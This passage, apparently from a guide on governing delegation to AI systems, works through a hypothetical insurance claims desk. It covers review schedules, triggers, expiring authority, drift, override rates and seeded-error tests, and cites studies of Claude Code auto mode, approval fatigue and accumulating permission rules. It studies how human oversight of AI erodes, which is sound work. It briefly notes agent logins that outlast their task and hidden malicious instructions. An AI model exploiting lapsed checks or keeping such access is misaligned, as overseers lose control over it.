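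In the protocol's example, a role has a regulatory score of 0.62. If the score rises by 0.05 a year, it reaches the 0.70 threshold after 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 years, or about 19 months. But the protocol calculates scores only for years 1, 3 and 5. The score passes in year 1 at 0.67 and fails in year 3 at 0.77, so the re-evaluation falls in year 3. The bank would therefore keep the approval for almost 17 months after its own projected score reached the threshold. A role whose score rose by only 0.01 a year would reach 0.70 in year 8, after the last calculation, and would receive no re-evaluation date.

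The error is easy to correct, because dividing the remaining distance by the yearly change gives the crossing date. The protocol also calls for quarterly re-evaluation of ordinary approvals. If conditional approvals are also re-evaluated quarterly and the score rises as projected, a reviewer would find the problem by month 21, making the year-3 date unnecessary.

The yearly changes are harder to defend. They are the judgement of the lab's own experts, and the crossing date depends heavily on them. The score of 0.62 would cross the threshold after 2.7 years if regulatory risk rose by 0.03 a year, but after only one year if it rose by 0.08. A straight-line projection also suits regulation poorly, since a new law usually takes effect on a known date, which an organisation could put in its calendar. The protocol's software doesn't yet make these projections, and a study comparing its decisions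 with past results has no reported findings.

The same method can set a date for reconsidering work that people have kept, which few other schemes do. A role with a resilience score of 0.75 stays with people today. If the risk falls by 0.02 a year, the score drops below 0.70 after two and a half years, and the protocol would reopen the question in year 3. The review would come only six months after the score drops below 0.70, and the work would stay with people until then.

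### Adjusting authority continuously

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a policy that revises a system's authority at every decision. An AI system and an independently tested reference method each recommend an action, and the organisation carries out a weighted average of the two:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

When α is 0, the organisation follows the reference method, and when α is 1, it follows the AI. As evidence arrives, the policy updates its estimate of current conditions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It reduces α when the estimate is uncertain, changes abruptly or points to bad outcomes. Managers control α only indirectly, by setting a caution parameter that determines how strongly these risks reduce it.

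The paper tests the policy on simulated investment portfolios. When the AI became unreliable partway through, the portfolio's largest fall in value averaged 12.5% under the policy, compared with 34.8% when the AI had full control. With an excellent AI, however, the portfolio grew more slowly under the policy (6.1% a year) than under the AI alone (8.9%), though still faster than under the reference method (4.7%).

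The results were worse in a replay of real market data. When the AI was reliable, the policy achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. In a further test, the researcher gradually improved the AI's evidence. The policy raised α from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The paper describes the policy as a means of governance, not of maximising returns, but an organisation would still want to know why giving better evidence more weight led to worse results.

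The method would also be harder to use at the claims desk. The insurer could average two estimates of a repair bill, but it can't average a decision to pay a claim with a decision to refuse it. Investors see prices every day, whereas the insurer may learn of a wrong refusal only when the customer complains weeks later, if at all.

People's corrections can also conceal a decline in the system, a problem Azevedo calls masking. Suppose the system's error rate on larger claims rises from 5% to 7%, so that it gets 2,800 wrong each year, but the clerks work harder and correct 1,600 of them. Customers still receive 1,200 wrong outcomes, or 3%. A policy based only on final outcomes would not reduce the system's authority. Azevedo therefore recommends basing authority on the system's results before anybody corrects them.

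If the insurer could overcome these problems, continuous adjustment would be much faster than a review. It might detect the doubled error rate in January within a week and prevent most of the 1,400 extra mistakes. But if the software could move the delegation limit by up to $5 each working day, the limit could rise from $500 to $1,000 in 100 working days. This isn't quite drift, because managers would have approved the rule that moved the limit, but nobody would have considered whether a machine should settle $1,000 claims.

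A compromise is to let the software reduce its own authority immediately but require the accountable owner to approve any increase. The limit may then stay too low for a while, which creates some extra handling. Alternatively, the insurer could let the limit move between $400 and $600 and hold a review when it reaches either end.

Automatic adjustment also has to ignore changes that don't matter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) tests whether a framework can alter an agent's authority when the evidence supporting that authority changes, and leave it alone otherwise. The tests include changes that clearly matter and irrelevant ones, but omit the cases in between, where a change calls for a fresh check but the authority should stay as it was.

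### Triggers and their thresholds

A trigger needs a threshold, or people will argue about whether it has occurred. The table gives example triggers for the claims desk and the first action to take when each occurs.

| Trigger | Threshold | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any version | Test it on past claims before it decides alone |
| New tool or data source | Anything that lets the system read or do something new | Keep it switched off until the accountable owner approves it |
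| Changed case mix | The customers with a 14% error rate reach 12% of claims | Measure the system's error rate again |
| Reversals | 70 small-claim decisions reversed in a month | Look for a common cause |
| Incident | One case of serious harm, or the same mistake on 50 claims | Stop the system making that type of decision |
| Staff cut | Claims per clerk rise by 10% | Measure the catch rate |

The insurer can calculate some of these thresholds from figures it already has. If the customers with the 14% error rate grew from 10% to 12% of claims, the system's average error rate would rise from 5% to 5.2%. The break-even point would then be $11/0.022 = $500, the same as the written limit. Any further growth would make the limit too high.

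The threshold for reversals has to allow for chance. The system makes about 250 mistakes a month on small claims. If customers successfully contest one in five, the insurer reverses about 50 decisions in an ordinary month. Random variation alone would then start a review about three times a year if the threshold were 55, but less than once in ten years if it were 70. If the error rate rose to 7%, reversals would average 70 a month, and the higher threshold would probably trigger a review within two or three months. The insurer could learn of smaller increases only from a scheduled review.

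The threshold for staff cuts depends on the assumption that the catch rate falls as fast as the workload rises. If one clerk in ten left, each remaining clerk would have 11% more claims, and the catch rate would fall from 40% to 36%. A clerk's check would then pay for itself only on claims above about $610. The same threshold would also apply if the number of claims rose without a matching rise in staff.

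A trigger doesn't have to reopen the whole allocation. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. A major change to the model invalidates evidence that depends critically on it, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch only requires somebody to confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model stays valid. On the claims desk, a new model would invalidate the system's 5% error rate but not the clerks' 3% or the $12 handling cost. The scheme doesn't add up small changes, so twenty patches could transform a system without any of them requiring a new test. Srivastava suggests organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes.

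Faulty evidence should also trigger a review, even if the system has not changed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, lists faulty evidence as a reason to suspend or revoke a certificate, along with serious incidents, changes beyond the approved scope and new regulatory thresholds. If the insurer discovered that its sample of 1,000 past claims left out every claim from one region, it would need to reconsider the $500 limit immediately.

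### Authority that expires unless someone renews it

Under expiry by default, the system loses some of its authority unless someone renews it. For example, a security team might let an AI agent disable suspicious accounts on its own until a set date. If the accountable person hasn't renewed the permission by then, the agent may still propose disabling an account but must wait for a person to approve.

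If nobody renewed the claims system's authority at the end of 2027, the fallback would add $55,000 a month in handling costs, nearly three times the cost of a review. That gives managers a strong reason both to hold the review on time and, equally, to renew the authority regardless of the findings.

Expiry also requires a fallback that is safer than the arrangement it replaces. If the existing clerks took on the small claims, they would have less time to check larger ones. The insurer could avoid a sudden rush by scheduling the review two or three months before the expiry date and arranging temporary staff. Where a lapse would be dangerous, as with software that blocks payments from stolen cards, control should pass to another safeguard or to a more senior manager.

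The date can differ between the system's tasks, and a limit on use can replace it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's login may remain valid after the task that justified it is over, and proposes limits on how many times an agent may use its authority. The claims system's authority could expire after 30,000 small claims, which would take six months at the present rate. If the rate doubled, the system could do damage twice as fast, but its authority would expire in three months. Under Srivastava's rules, an authorisation may not outlast the evidence it depends on. If the insurer trusts its measured error rate only until June 2027, the system's authority should expire then too.

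### How timing goes wrong

When every review ends in renewal, the reviews may be a formality or the allocation may still be right, and reviewers can't tell which from the number of renewals. They learn more if they write down before each review which results would change the allocation. If nobody can name such a result, the review has no purpose. The insurer might decide, for instance, to lower the limit if the system's error rate exceeds 5.2%. If reviewers then measure 5.8% and renew the $500 limit anyway, they have to explain why.

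Triggers fail when nobody watches for them. The supplier may update the model without telling the insurer, or the complaints team may count reversals without knowing that 70 in a month should trigger a review. An automated alarm also fails if its messages go to an employee who has left. Each trigger therefore needs a named person to watch for it, a source of information and an occasional drill, such as a false report of a new model to see whether a review begins.

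Review dates are easy to postpone because each short delay adds little cost. If the insurer held its six-monthly reviews every nine months, the average yearly cost would rise only from $80,000 to about $87,000. But if repeated delays stretched the interval to two years, the cost would more than double to $170,000. Canada's government also reviewed its directive less often than its own six-month rule required. An expiry date limits such delays, provided managers can't extend it without giving a reason. Srivastava requires every exception to have a recorded rationale, a named approver and its own expiry date.

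Finally, an organisation may schedule more reviews than it can do well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who must reauthorise too often grow tired and grant broad standing approvals, and that reauthorising too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. For an insurer with 40 allocations like the claims desk's, reviewing each one every six months would take 80 reviews a year, at a cost of $1.6 million. If it had staff for only 40 reviews but rushed through all 80, the reviewers would renew every allocation.

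Under the interval formula, the cheapest response to a shortage of reviewers is to lengthen every interval by the same factor, so that quarterly reviews become six-monthly and six-monthly reviews become yearly. This is reasonable for ordinary losses, but it also delays the reviews that guard against rare disasters. Srivastava would instead first fund reviews where the possible consequences are most serious, reserve some capacity for random audits, and give a governance committee a list of the reviews that nobody has the resources to do. The committee could then hire more reviewers or withdraw authority from the systems that would go unreviewed.

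## Finding out who actually decides

Reviewers need to know who decides now before they can settle who should, so their first task is to compare the allocation register with the system's logs and permissions, the desk's staffing and the work itself. If practice has drifted from the register, a review that relies on the register alone will reconsider an arrangement that no longer exists.

### Four kinds of evidence

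Suppose the insurer's reviewer begins with a year of logs and finds that clerks approved 34,000 of the 40,000 larger claims in under ten seconds each, without opening the file. The system in effect decided those claims as well as the 60,000 small ones, so its share was 94% rather than the 60% in the register, and the clerks decided at most 6,000 claims.

The 94% is an estimate, because a clerk who spoke to the customer yesterday may not need to open the file today, and a clerk who opens a file may not read it. The reviewer chose the ten-second threshold herself, so she should check how much the result changes at five seconds and at thirty.

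Permissions show what the system could do, including actions it has not yet taken. The reviewer lists every action the system's login allows and looks for a register entry that covers it. If the login can release a $5,000 payment without a clerk, she should search the logs for large payments that no clerk approved. She should also find out who can change the $500 limit in the software, because that person holds a decision right in practice even if the register gives it to someone else.

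Staffing figures show what people have time to do. If the $12 handling cost pays for 15 minutes of a clerk's time, checking 40,000 claims takes 10,000 hours a year. Even if the clerks spent 15 minutes on each of the 6,000 claims they didn't rush, the logs would account for only about 1,600 hours. They may spend the other 8,400 on something useful, such as answering calls from customers whose small claims the system refused, but that work isn't in the register.

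To find out, the reviewer has to sit with some clerks and watch. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of a unit that makes radioactive medicines, found that operators did not entirely trust their machine's automation, although the unit's own report stated otherwise. They had added their own steps to the official procedure. The study warns that audits can find deviations and still miss the gap between how people imagine the work and how they do it. Clerks probably open more files while somebody is watching, so the reviewer can compare the logs from those days with the same clerks' logs from other weeks.

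She can also look at who makes the choices within a single claim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has done a similar analysis of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The classifier used only the transcripts, so its results can't show how much thought a user gave to a suggestion before accepting it.

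The reviewer could do the same by hand for 100 claims. For each claim, she would list choices such as which receipts to request, which policy clause applies and what the repair should cost, and mark whether the clerk or the system made each one.

### Six forms of drift

Drift can take several forms, and a reviewer who looks only for careless approval will miss the others.

| Form | Example on the claims desk | Sign |
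|---|---|---|
| Approval becomes a formality | Clerks approve larger claims unread | Approvals take seconds and files stay closed |
| The system handles new kinds of case | It begins to settle travel claims as well as repairs | The logs contain claim types with no register entry |
| Permissions accumulate | The login keeps access that a finished project needed | The login allows actions that no register entry covers |
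| An update changes behaviour | A new version refuses claims that the old one passed to clerks | Refusals or referrals jump on the day of the update |
| Advice becomes the default | Recommendations take effect if no clerk acts within two days | Larger claims close with no clerk's decision attached |
| People take decisions back | Clerks raise small estimates to $500 so that the claims come to them | Claims cluster at or just above the limit |

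People can give an automated system a lot of authority through small permissions that each seem reasonable. Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a command, and users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules cover every program in a given language, so they let the agent do almost anything. A user who writes one for an afternoon's work may still have it months later. The logs then show fewer prompts, and a reviewer could conclude that the system is doing less when it has in fact gained authority.

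A supplier's update can change who approves an agent's actions, as the same announcement shows. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans ran by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and large companies on the Enterprise plan had time to consider the change first. At a small firm on the Team plan that took no notice, approval passed from its employees to the supplier's software. Even if the classifier made better decisions, this was drift, because nobody with authority at the firm had approved the change.

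People take decisions back more quietly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who use auto mode for most of their work but make exceptions. One verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Another won't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These are a supplier's accounts of its own customers. The engineers didn't hide these exceptions, but each chose his own.

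Such personal lines may matter more than the type of work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 software developers how much autonomy they gave AI agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If claims clerks vary as much, a single register entry covers several different practices. The reviewer should break her figures down by clerk, since most of the 34,000 unread approvals could come from a few people or one shift.

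### How sensible departures accumulate

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

Leveson, Allen and Storey describe one such departure in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*. On board a radar aircraft, one controller directed aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone, and a second took over once they were inside. But helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone and spent little time there, so handing them over twice probably seemed a waste of effort, and the first controller kept them. This appeared safe until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The second controller did not know about them, and nobody warned the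 fighter pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area.

Snook blames a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when they sat side by side. The disagreement matters for preventing a repetition, because repairing the terminal would not change the controllers' usual practice.

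The operation had safeguards against drift. Experienced staff flew with each new crew to explain how things were really done, but that day one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and nap. The operation's commander thought coordination was working well. He flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at that squadron's briefings, so he assumed every squadron received them. But the F-16 squadron's leader had gone out of his way to get them, and the F-15 pilots who fired had not received them. An insurance manager who judged the whole desk by the one careful team she sits with would make the same mistake.

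A practice can spread in this way because nothing bad happens at first. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on safety in healthcare, describes how staff come to see poor practice as normal when it does not lead to harm. On the claims desk, a team leader might tell clerks after a storm to approve claims from one trusted repair shop without opening the files. The backlog clears and nobody complains, so the clerks extend the habit to other shops, and new recruits learn it as the procedure. When the trusted shop changes hands and starts to inflate its bills, the clerks don't notice because they no longer open the files, although nobody ever decided to stop checking for good.

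### When the register is too strict

Some departures show that the register was wrong. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, a study of hospital payment systems, notes that workarounds often begin as improvised fixes for processes that are badly designed, unworkable or too restrictive.

Suppose that 5,000 of the unopened files are claims for windscreens, which a repair chain replaces at a fixed price of $600. The system gets one in 200 of these wrong. Even a clerk who caught every mistake would save an average of 0.005 × $600 = $3 a claim, while her check adds $11 to the cost of handling it. The clerks who stopped reading these files used their time better than if they had followed the register. The insurer set its limit from an average over all claims, and the clerks found a type that the average didn't fit.

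Rules that are too strict can also weaken the checks that matter. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks. Similarly, a clerk who has approved 5,000 windscreen claims without reading them may do the same with a claim for storm damage.

A successful workaround can hide the fault that made it necessary. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) describes how clinicians' adaptations keep care going while making their organisation less aware of the risk. The reviewer should therefore record the clerks' windscreen practice even though it does no harm, and check whether it still serves the purpose of the human step. If the law required a person to decide these claims, or customers had been promised that a person would, the practice would be a breach even if it saved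 money.

### Lost attention or a different kind of supervision

People who approve requests without reading them may have stopped paying attention, or they may now supervise in another way. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, because coding agents record what their users approve and when they step in.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and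 December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still supervise the agent, but at a different point in the work.

Other figures suggest that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic put the share at 97% in August 2026. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so the same people may pay more attention when the question seems worth their time.

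Surveys support both interpretations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. But 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during a task, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers oversee an agent from the time they configure it and plan its work until they verify the results. A log of approvals would not record most of the oversight that these two studies describe.

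Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who grant agents more autonomy make up for it with other checks, as would be expected if supervision had only moved. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they did not use significantly more safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what agents did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how quickly or how often people interrupted agents.

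Anthropic's data can't settle the question either. Users who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. By default, the software asks new users to approve every action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people turning off a setting they never wanted. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 could mean that the agent needed less help or that staff were less watchful. The doubled success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

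The interruptions are weak evidence that people prevent harm, because a person who is good at keeping an agent on course can still approve a dangerous action. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for the interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

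Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells agents that work with fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the mode protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

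Both interpretations probably fit some users, but the second is harder to apply to the claims desk. Anthropic notes that people can test software before they release it, and that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. On the desk, approval sends the payment, so there is nothing left to interrupt. If the clerks had moved to another kind of supervision, the reviewer would expect to find signs of it, such as clerks choosing which files to open by some sensible rule, or going back over paid claims and recovering money. Without such signs, and leaving aside simple cases like the windscreens, the most likely explanation for the unread approvals is that nobody is checking.

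### What the override rate can show

Over the year, the clerks changed 800 of the 40,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2%. A manager can't tell from this figure alone whether the system is excellent or the clerks are idle.

It becomes useful when the reviewer sets it against the system's error rate. Let *o* be the override rate, *e* the error rate and *k* the catch rate, and let *s* be the share of correct recommendations that clerks change by mistake. Every override changes either a wrong recommendation or a right one, so if clerks correct every wrong recommendation they change,

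*o* = *k* × *e* + *s* × (1 − *e*).

Because *s* can't be less than zero, *k* can't be more than *o*/*e*. For the desk, that limit is 2%/5% = 40%. If a clerk sometimes replaces one wrong amount with another, the catch rate is lower still.

The upper bound is only as accurate as the error rate used to calculate it. Given the sampling error in the insurer's 5%, the bound could be from about 31% to 55%. The reviewer also needs a current error rate, measured on the larger claims.

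The catch rate listed in the register, about 40%, is correct only if every override was right. The timing data make this doubtful. All 800 overrides must come from the 6,000 claims that the clerks didn't approve within ten seconds. If the system errs on those at the average rate of 5%, they contain only 300 errors, and the catch rate is at most 15%. A catch rate of 40% would require 800 errors among the 6,000 claims, a rate of 13%, compared with 3.5% among the 34,000 approved within ten seconds. That is possible if the clerks can tell from the summary which claims look suspicious.

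Three desks with the same 98% agreement could therefore produce very different results.

| Desk | System's errors | Errors clerks correct | Catch rate | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful clerks | 800 | 800 | 100% | 0 |
| Present system, every override right | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 1,200 |
| Present system, files opened at random | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 2,200 |

At the last desk, the other 500 overrides replace correct recommendations with wrong ones. The insurer would pay for 40,000 checks and end up with 200 more mistakes than if the system had decided alone.

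The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 97% approval rate. The company infers from it that many users click without thinking, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell careful approval from careless, as the insurer would if it seeded the clerks' queue with errors.

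## Testing what the machine and the human each contribute

To decide whether clerks should keep approving the larger claims, the insurer needs the error rates of three arrangements: the system alone, a clerk alone, and a clerk who starts from the system's recommendation. It has the first two, 5% and 3%, but has never measured the third, even though every larger claim is handled that way. The register contains only an assumed catch rate of 40%.

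Comparing the joint rate with the rate for clerks working alone shows whether the system's recommendations help them, and comparing it with the rate for the system alone shows what the clerks add. An insurer that made only the first comparison could keep paying for clerks' approvals even if the system did better without them.

All three rates must come from the same kinds of claim. If clerks decided only complicated storm claims from scratch, they would look worse than the system simply because their work was harder.

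### Handling some claims twice

The insurer can measure all three rates by handling a small random sample of claims twice. Over a year it might pick 1,000 of the 40,000 larger claims. One clerk handles each claim as usual, without knowing that it is in the sample. Another decides it independently, without seeing the system's recommendation. The software stores that recommendation. A senior assessor then works out the right outcome without knowing where each answer came from, and the customer receives the assessor's outcome.

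The assessor needs to study only the claims on which the three answers differ and a sample of those on which they agree. The answers can differ only if at least one is wrong, which at the expected error rates happens on fewer than 100 of the 1,000 claims. She needs the sample because clerks and software can make the same mistake. If she checks one agreed claim in ten, she should count each error she finds there as ten. The insurer also has to decide in advance how far apart two amounts must be to count as different, or two reasonable repair estimates will look like an error.

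Testing every arrangement on the same claims makes the comparison more precise. Suppose clerks correct 20 of the system's 50 errors and introduce no new ones, so the joint error rate is 3%. The margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 1.7 points if the system and the combination were tested on separate samples of 1,000 claims, but about 0.9 points if both were tested on the same 1,000.

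A clerk who sees no recommendation may guess that she is being tested and take more care than usual. The insurer can reduce this effect by hiding the recommendation on a few claims every week, so that working without it becomes routine.

A method that needs fewer resources has one clerk give both answers. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that operators record their own decision before they see the system's, where time allows. But a clerk who has just worked through a file can judge the recommendation much better than one who approves it in ten seconds, so this method would make the clerk and system together look better than they are in daily work.

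### Errors that nobody sees

Counting complaints would understate an insurer's error rate, so it can't replace this work. At the claims desk, customers successfully contest about 600 of the 60,000 small-claim decisions each year, which suggests an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. Customers who were overpaid have no reason to complain, and many who were wrongly refused don't know that they can.

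Other organisations face a harder version of this problem, because their decisions determine which outcomes they observe. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies it in bail hearings, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands a cash deposit. If the judge demands cash, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a promise alone.

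Their solution is to provide the machine's advice in a random half of cases. To see why this works, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it. A decision is wrong if the judge demands cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases someone who goes on to offend. Let *u* be the unknown number in each thousand who would behave well if released. Because the groups are random, *u* is about the same in both.

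Without advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 offend. The judge has therefore demanded cash from *u* − 560 people who would have behaved well, and the total number of wrong decisions is

(*u* − 560) + 140 = *u* − 420.

With advice, the judge releases 740 people, of whom 590 behave well and 150 offend, so the total is

(*u* − 590) + 150 = *u* − 440.

The advice prevents 20 wrong decisions per thousand, whatever *u* is, so we can know the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate. The method requires that the advice affect people only through the decision. It would fail if, for example, judges told people their risk scores and this changed how they behaved.

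Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores people's risk from their age and criminal history. Judges' decisions differed from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judges hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when they had. Seeing the advice changed some decisions but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

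The trial never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a best and a worst case for people the tool would have released but the judge did not. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. These are interim results from one county, and they concern advice on bail, where even experts predict badly.

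The insurer's position is easier, because an assessor can usually reopen a refused claim and check whether the policy covered it. She should do this before the garage scraps the damaged part.

### The airport model

Double handling shows how often the combination fails, but a sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 50 system errors, which is few to learn from. The insurer can test how well clerks catch mistakes by planting errors, as airports have done for at least two decades.

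Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, and real weapons are extremely rare. Threat image projection (TIP) adds fictional ones to the images. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe software that picks between 1% and 4% of bags and projects onto each a previously recorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other forbidden item. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the item was fictional, the software immediately displays a message identifying it, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If no item was projected, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, add that a message also appears when a screener misses a projected item.

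TIP is partly practice. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, so fictional weapons help keep screeners alert. The share of these weapons that a screener finds, her hit rate, is also used to measure her performance. EU rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores deserve this trust, using 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners had examined at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *m* times as long has reliability

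*mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. By the formula, 200 images would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 became harder as average hit rates rose to 90% and above, because scores bunched together near the top. In the last half-year, it took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

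The researchers also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real items past the screeners. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these tests, so the scores do reflect the ability to find real items. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or periods than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

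### A seeded test at the claims desk

The insurer could run its own test in six steps.

1. **Collect real mistakes.** The test team takes 100 closed claims on which the system erred and an assessor has since established the right outcome. Wrong payments, wrong refusals and wrong amounts appear in the same proportions as in the system's ordinary errors.
2. **Disguise them.** The team changes names, dates and contact details, and directs any telephone number to itself in case a clerk rings the customer.
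3. **Block the consequences.** The software marks each file behind the scenes so that it can't release a payment or send a letter.
4. **Mix them in at random.** Over three months, the 100 files join about 10,000 real claims. This raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 6%, so it should hardly change how alert the clerks are.
5. **Record what the clerk does.** She catches the error only if she reaches the right outcome. Replacing one wrong amount with another doesn't count.
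6. **Remove the file and tell her.** Once she has decided, the screen reveals that the claim was a test and what the right answer was.

Testing with whole past claims avoids a weakness of TIP in cabin baggage screening, where software inserts a fictional item into whichever bag is being screened. It also keeps the test from affecting customers, since nobody is waiting for the outcome of a closed claim.

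Suppose the clerks catch 20 of the 100 errors. The 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the register's assumption of 40% is almost certainly too high. The test doesn't show why the clerks missed the other 80. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can intervene effectively. To find out, the insurer could give the 80 files to other clerks with no time limit. If they find most of the errors, the desk is short of time or attention. If they don't, the clerks need training or the files lack the necessary evidence.

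### What approval adds

A clerk can also introduce an error by changing a correct recommendation. Seeded errors can't measure how often this happens, because every seeded recommendation is wrong. TIP has the same limitation, and Buser and colleagues had no data on false alarms. The double-handled sample can measure these wrongful changes, because about 950 of its 1,000 recommendations are correct. If clerks wrongly change about ten of those, the rate is about 1%.

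The joint error rate is the errors clerks miss plus the errors they add. With *e*, *k* and *s* again standing for the system's error rate, the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations spoiled, it is

*e*(1 − *k*) + *s*(1 − *e*)

On the desk's figures, that is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0495, or 4.95%.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Wrong outcomes, per year | Handling cost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
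| System alone | 5% | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Clerk alone | 3% | 1,200 | $480,000 |
| Both, at a 20% catch rate | 4.95% | 1,980 | $480,000 |
| Both, at a 70% catch rate | 2.45% | 980 | $480,000 |

Clerks' approval adds almost no accuracy. Clerks correct 400 errors a year but introduce 380, so the insurer spends an extra $440,000 to avoid 20 mistakes, or $22,000 for each. Together, these 780 changes are consistent with the 2% override rate in the logs, which a manager might have taken to mean that clerks were correcting 800 errors.

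The earlier break-even point of $1,100 for a 20% catch rate assumed that clerks never spoil a correct recommendation. Counting the ones they spoil raises it to $22,000. Clerks must catch 19% of the system's errors just to offset the errors they add, and the interval for their catch rate, 13% to 29%, includes that figure. Even if the system's 5% error rate and the clerks' 1% spoilage rate are exact, the true joint error rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 5.3%, so clerk approval may be slightly increasing errors.

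At a catch rate of 70%, the combination would be the most accurate option. Avoiding each mistake would cost about $430, which is reasonable for claims that average $1,000. The case for human approval therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, which few organisations measure.

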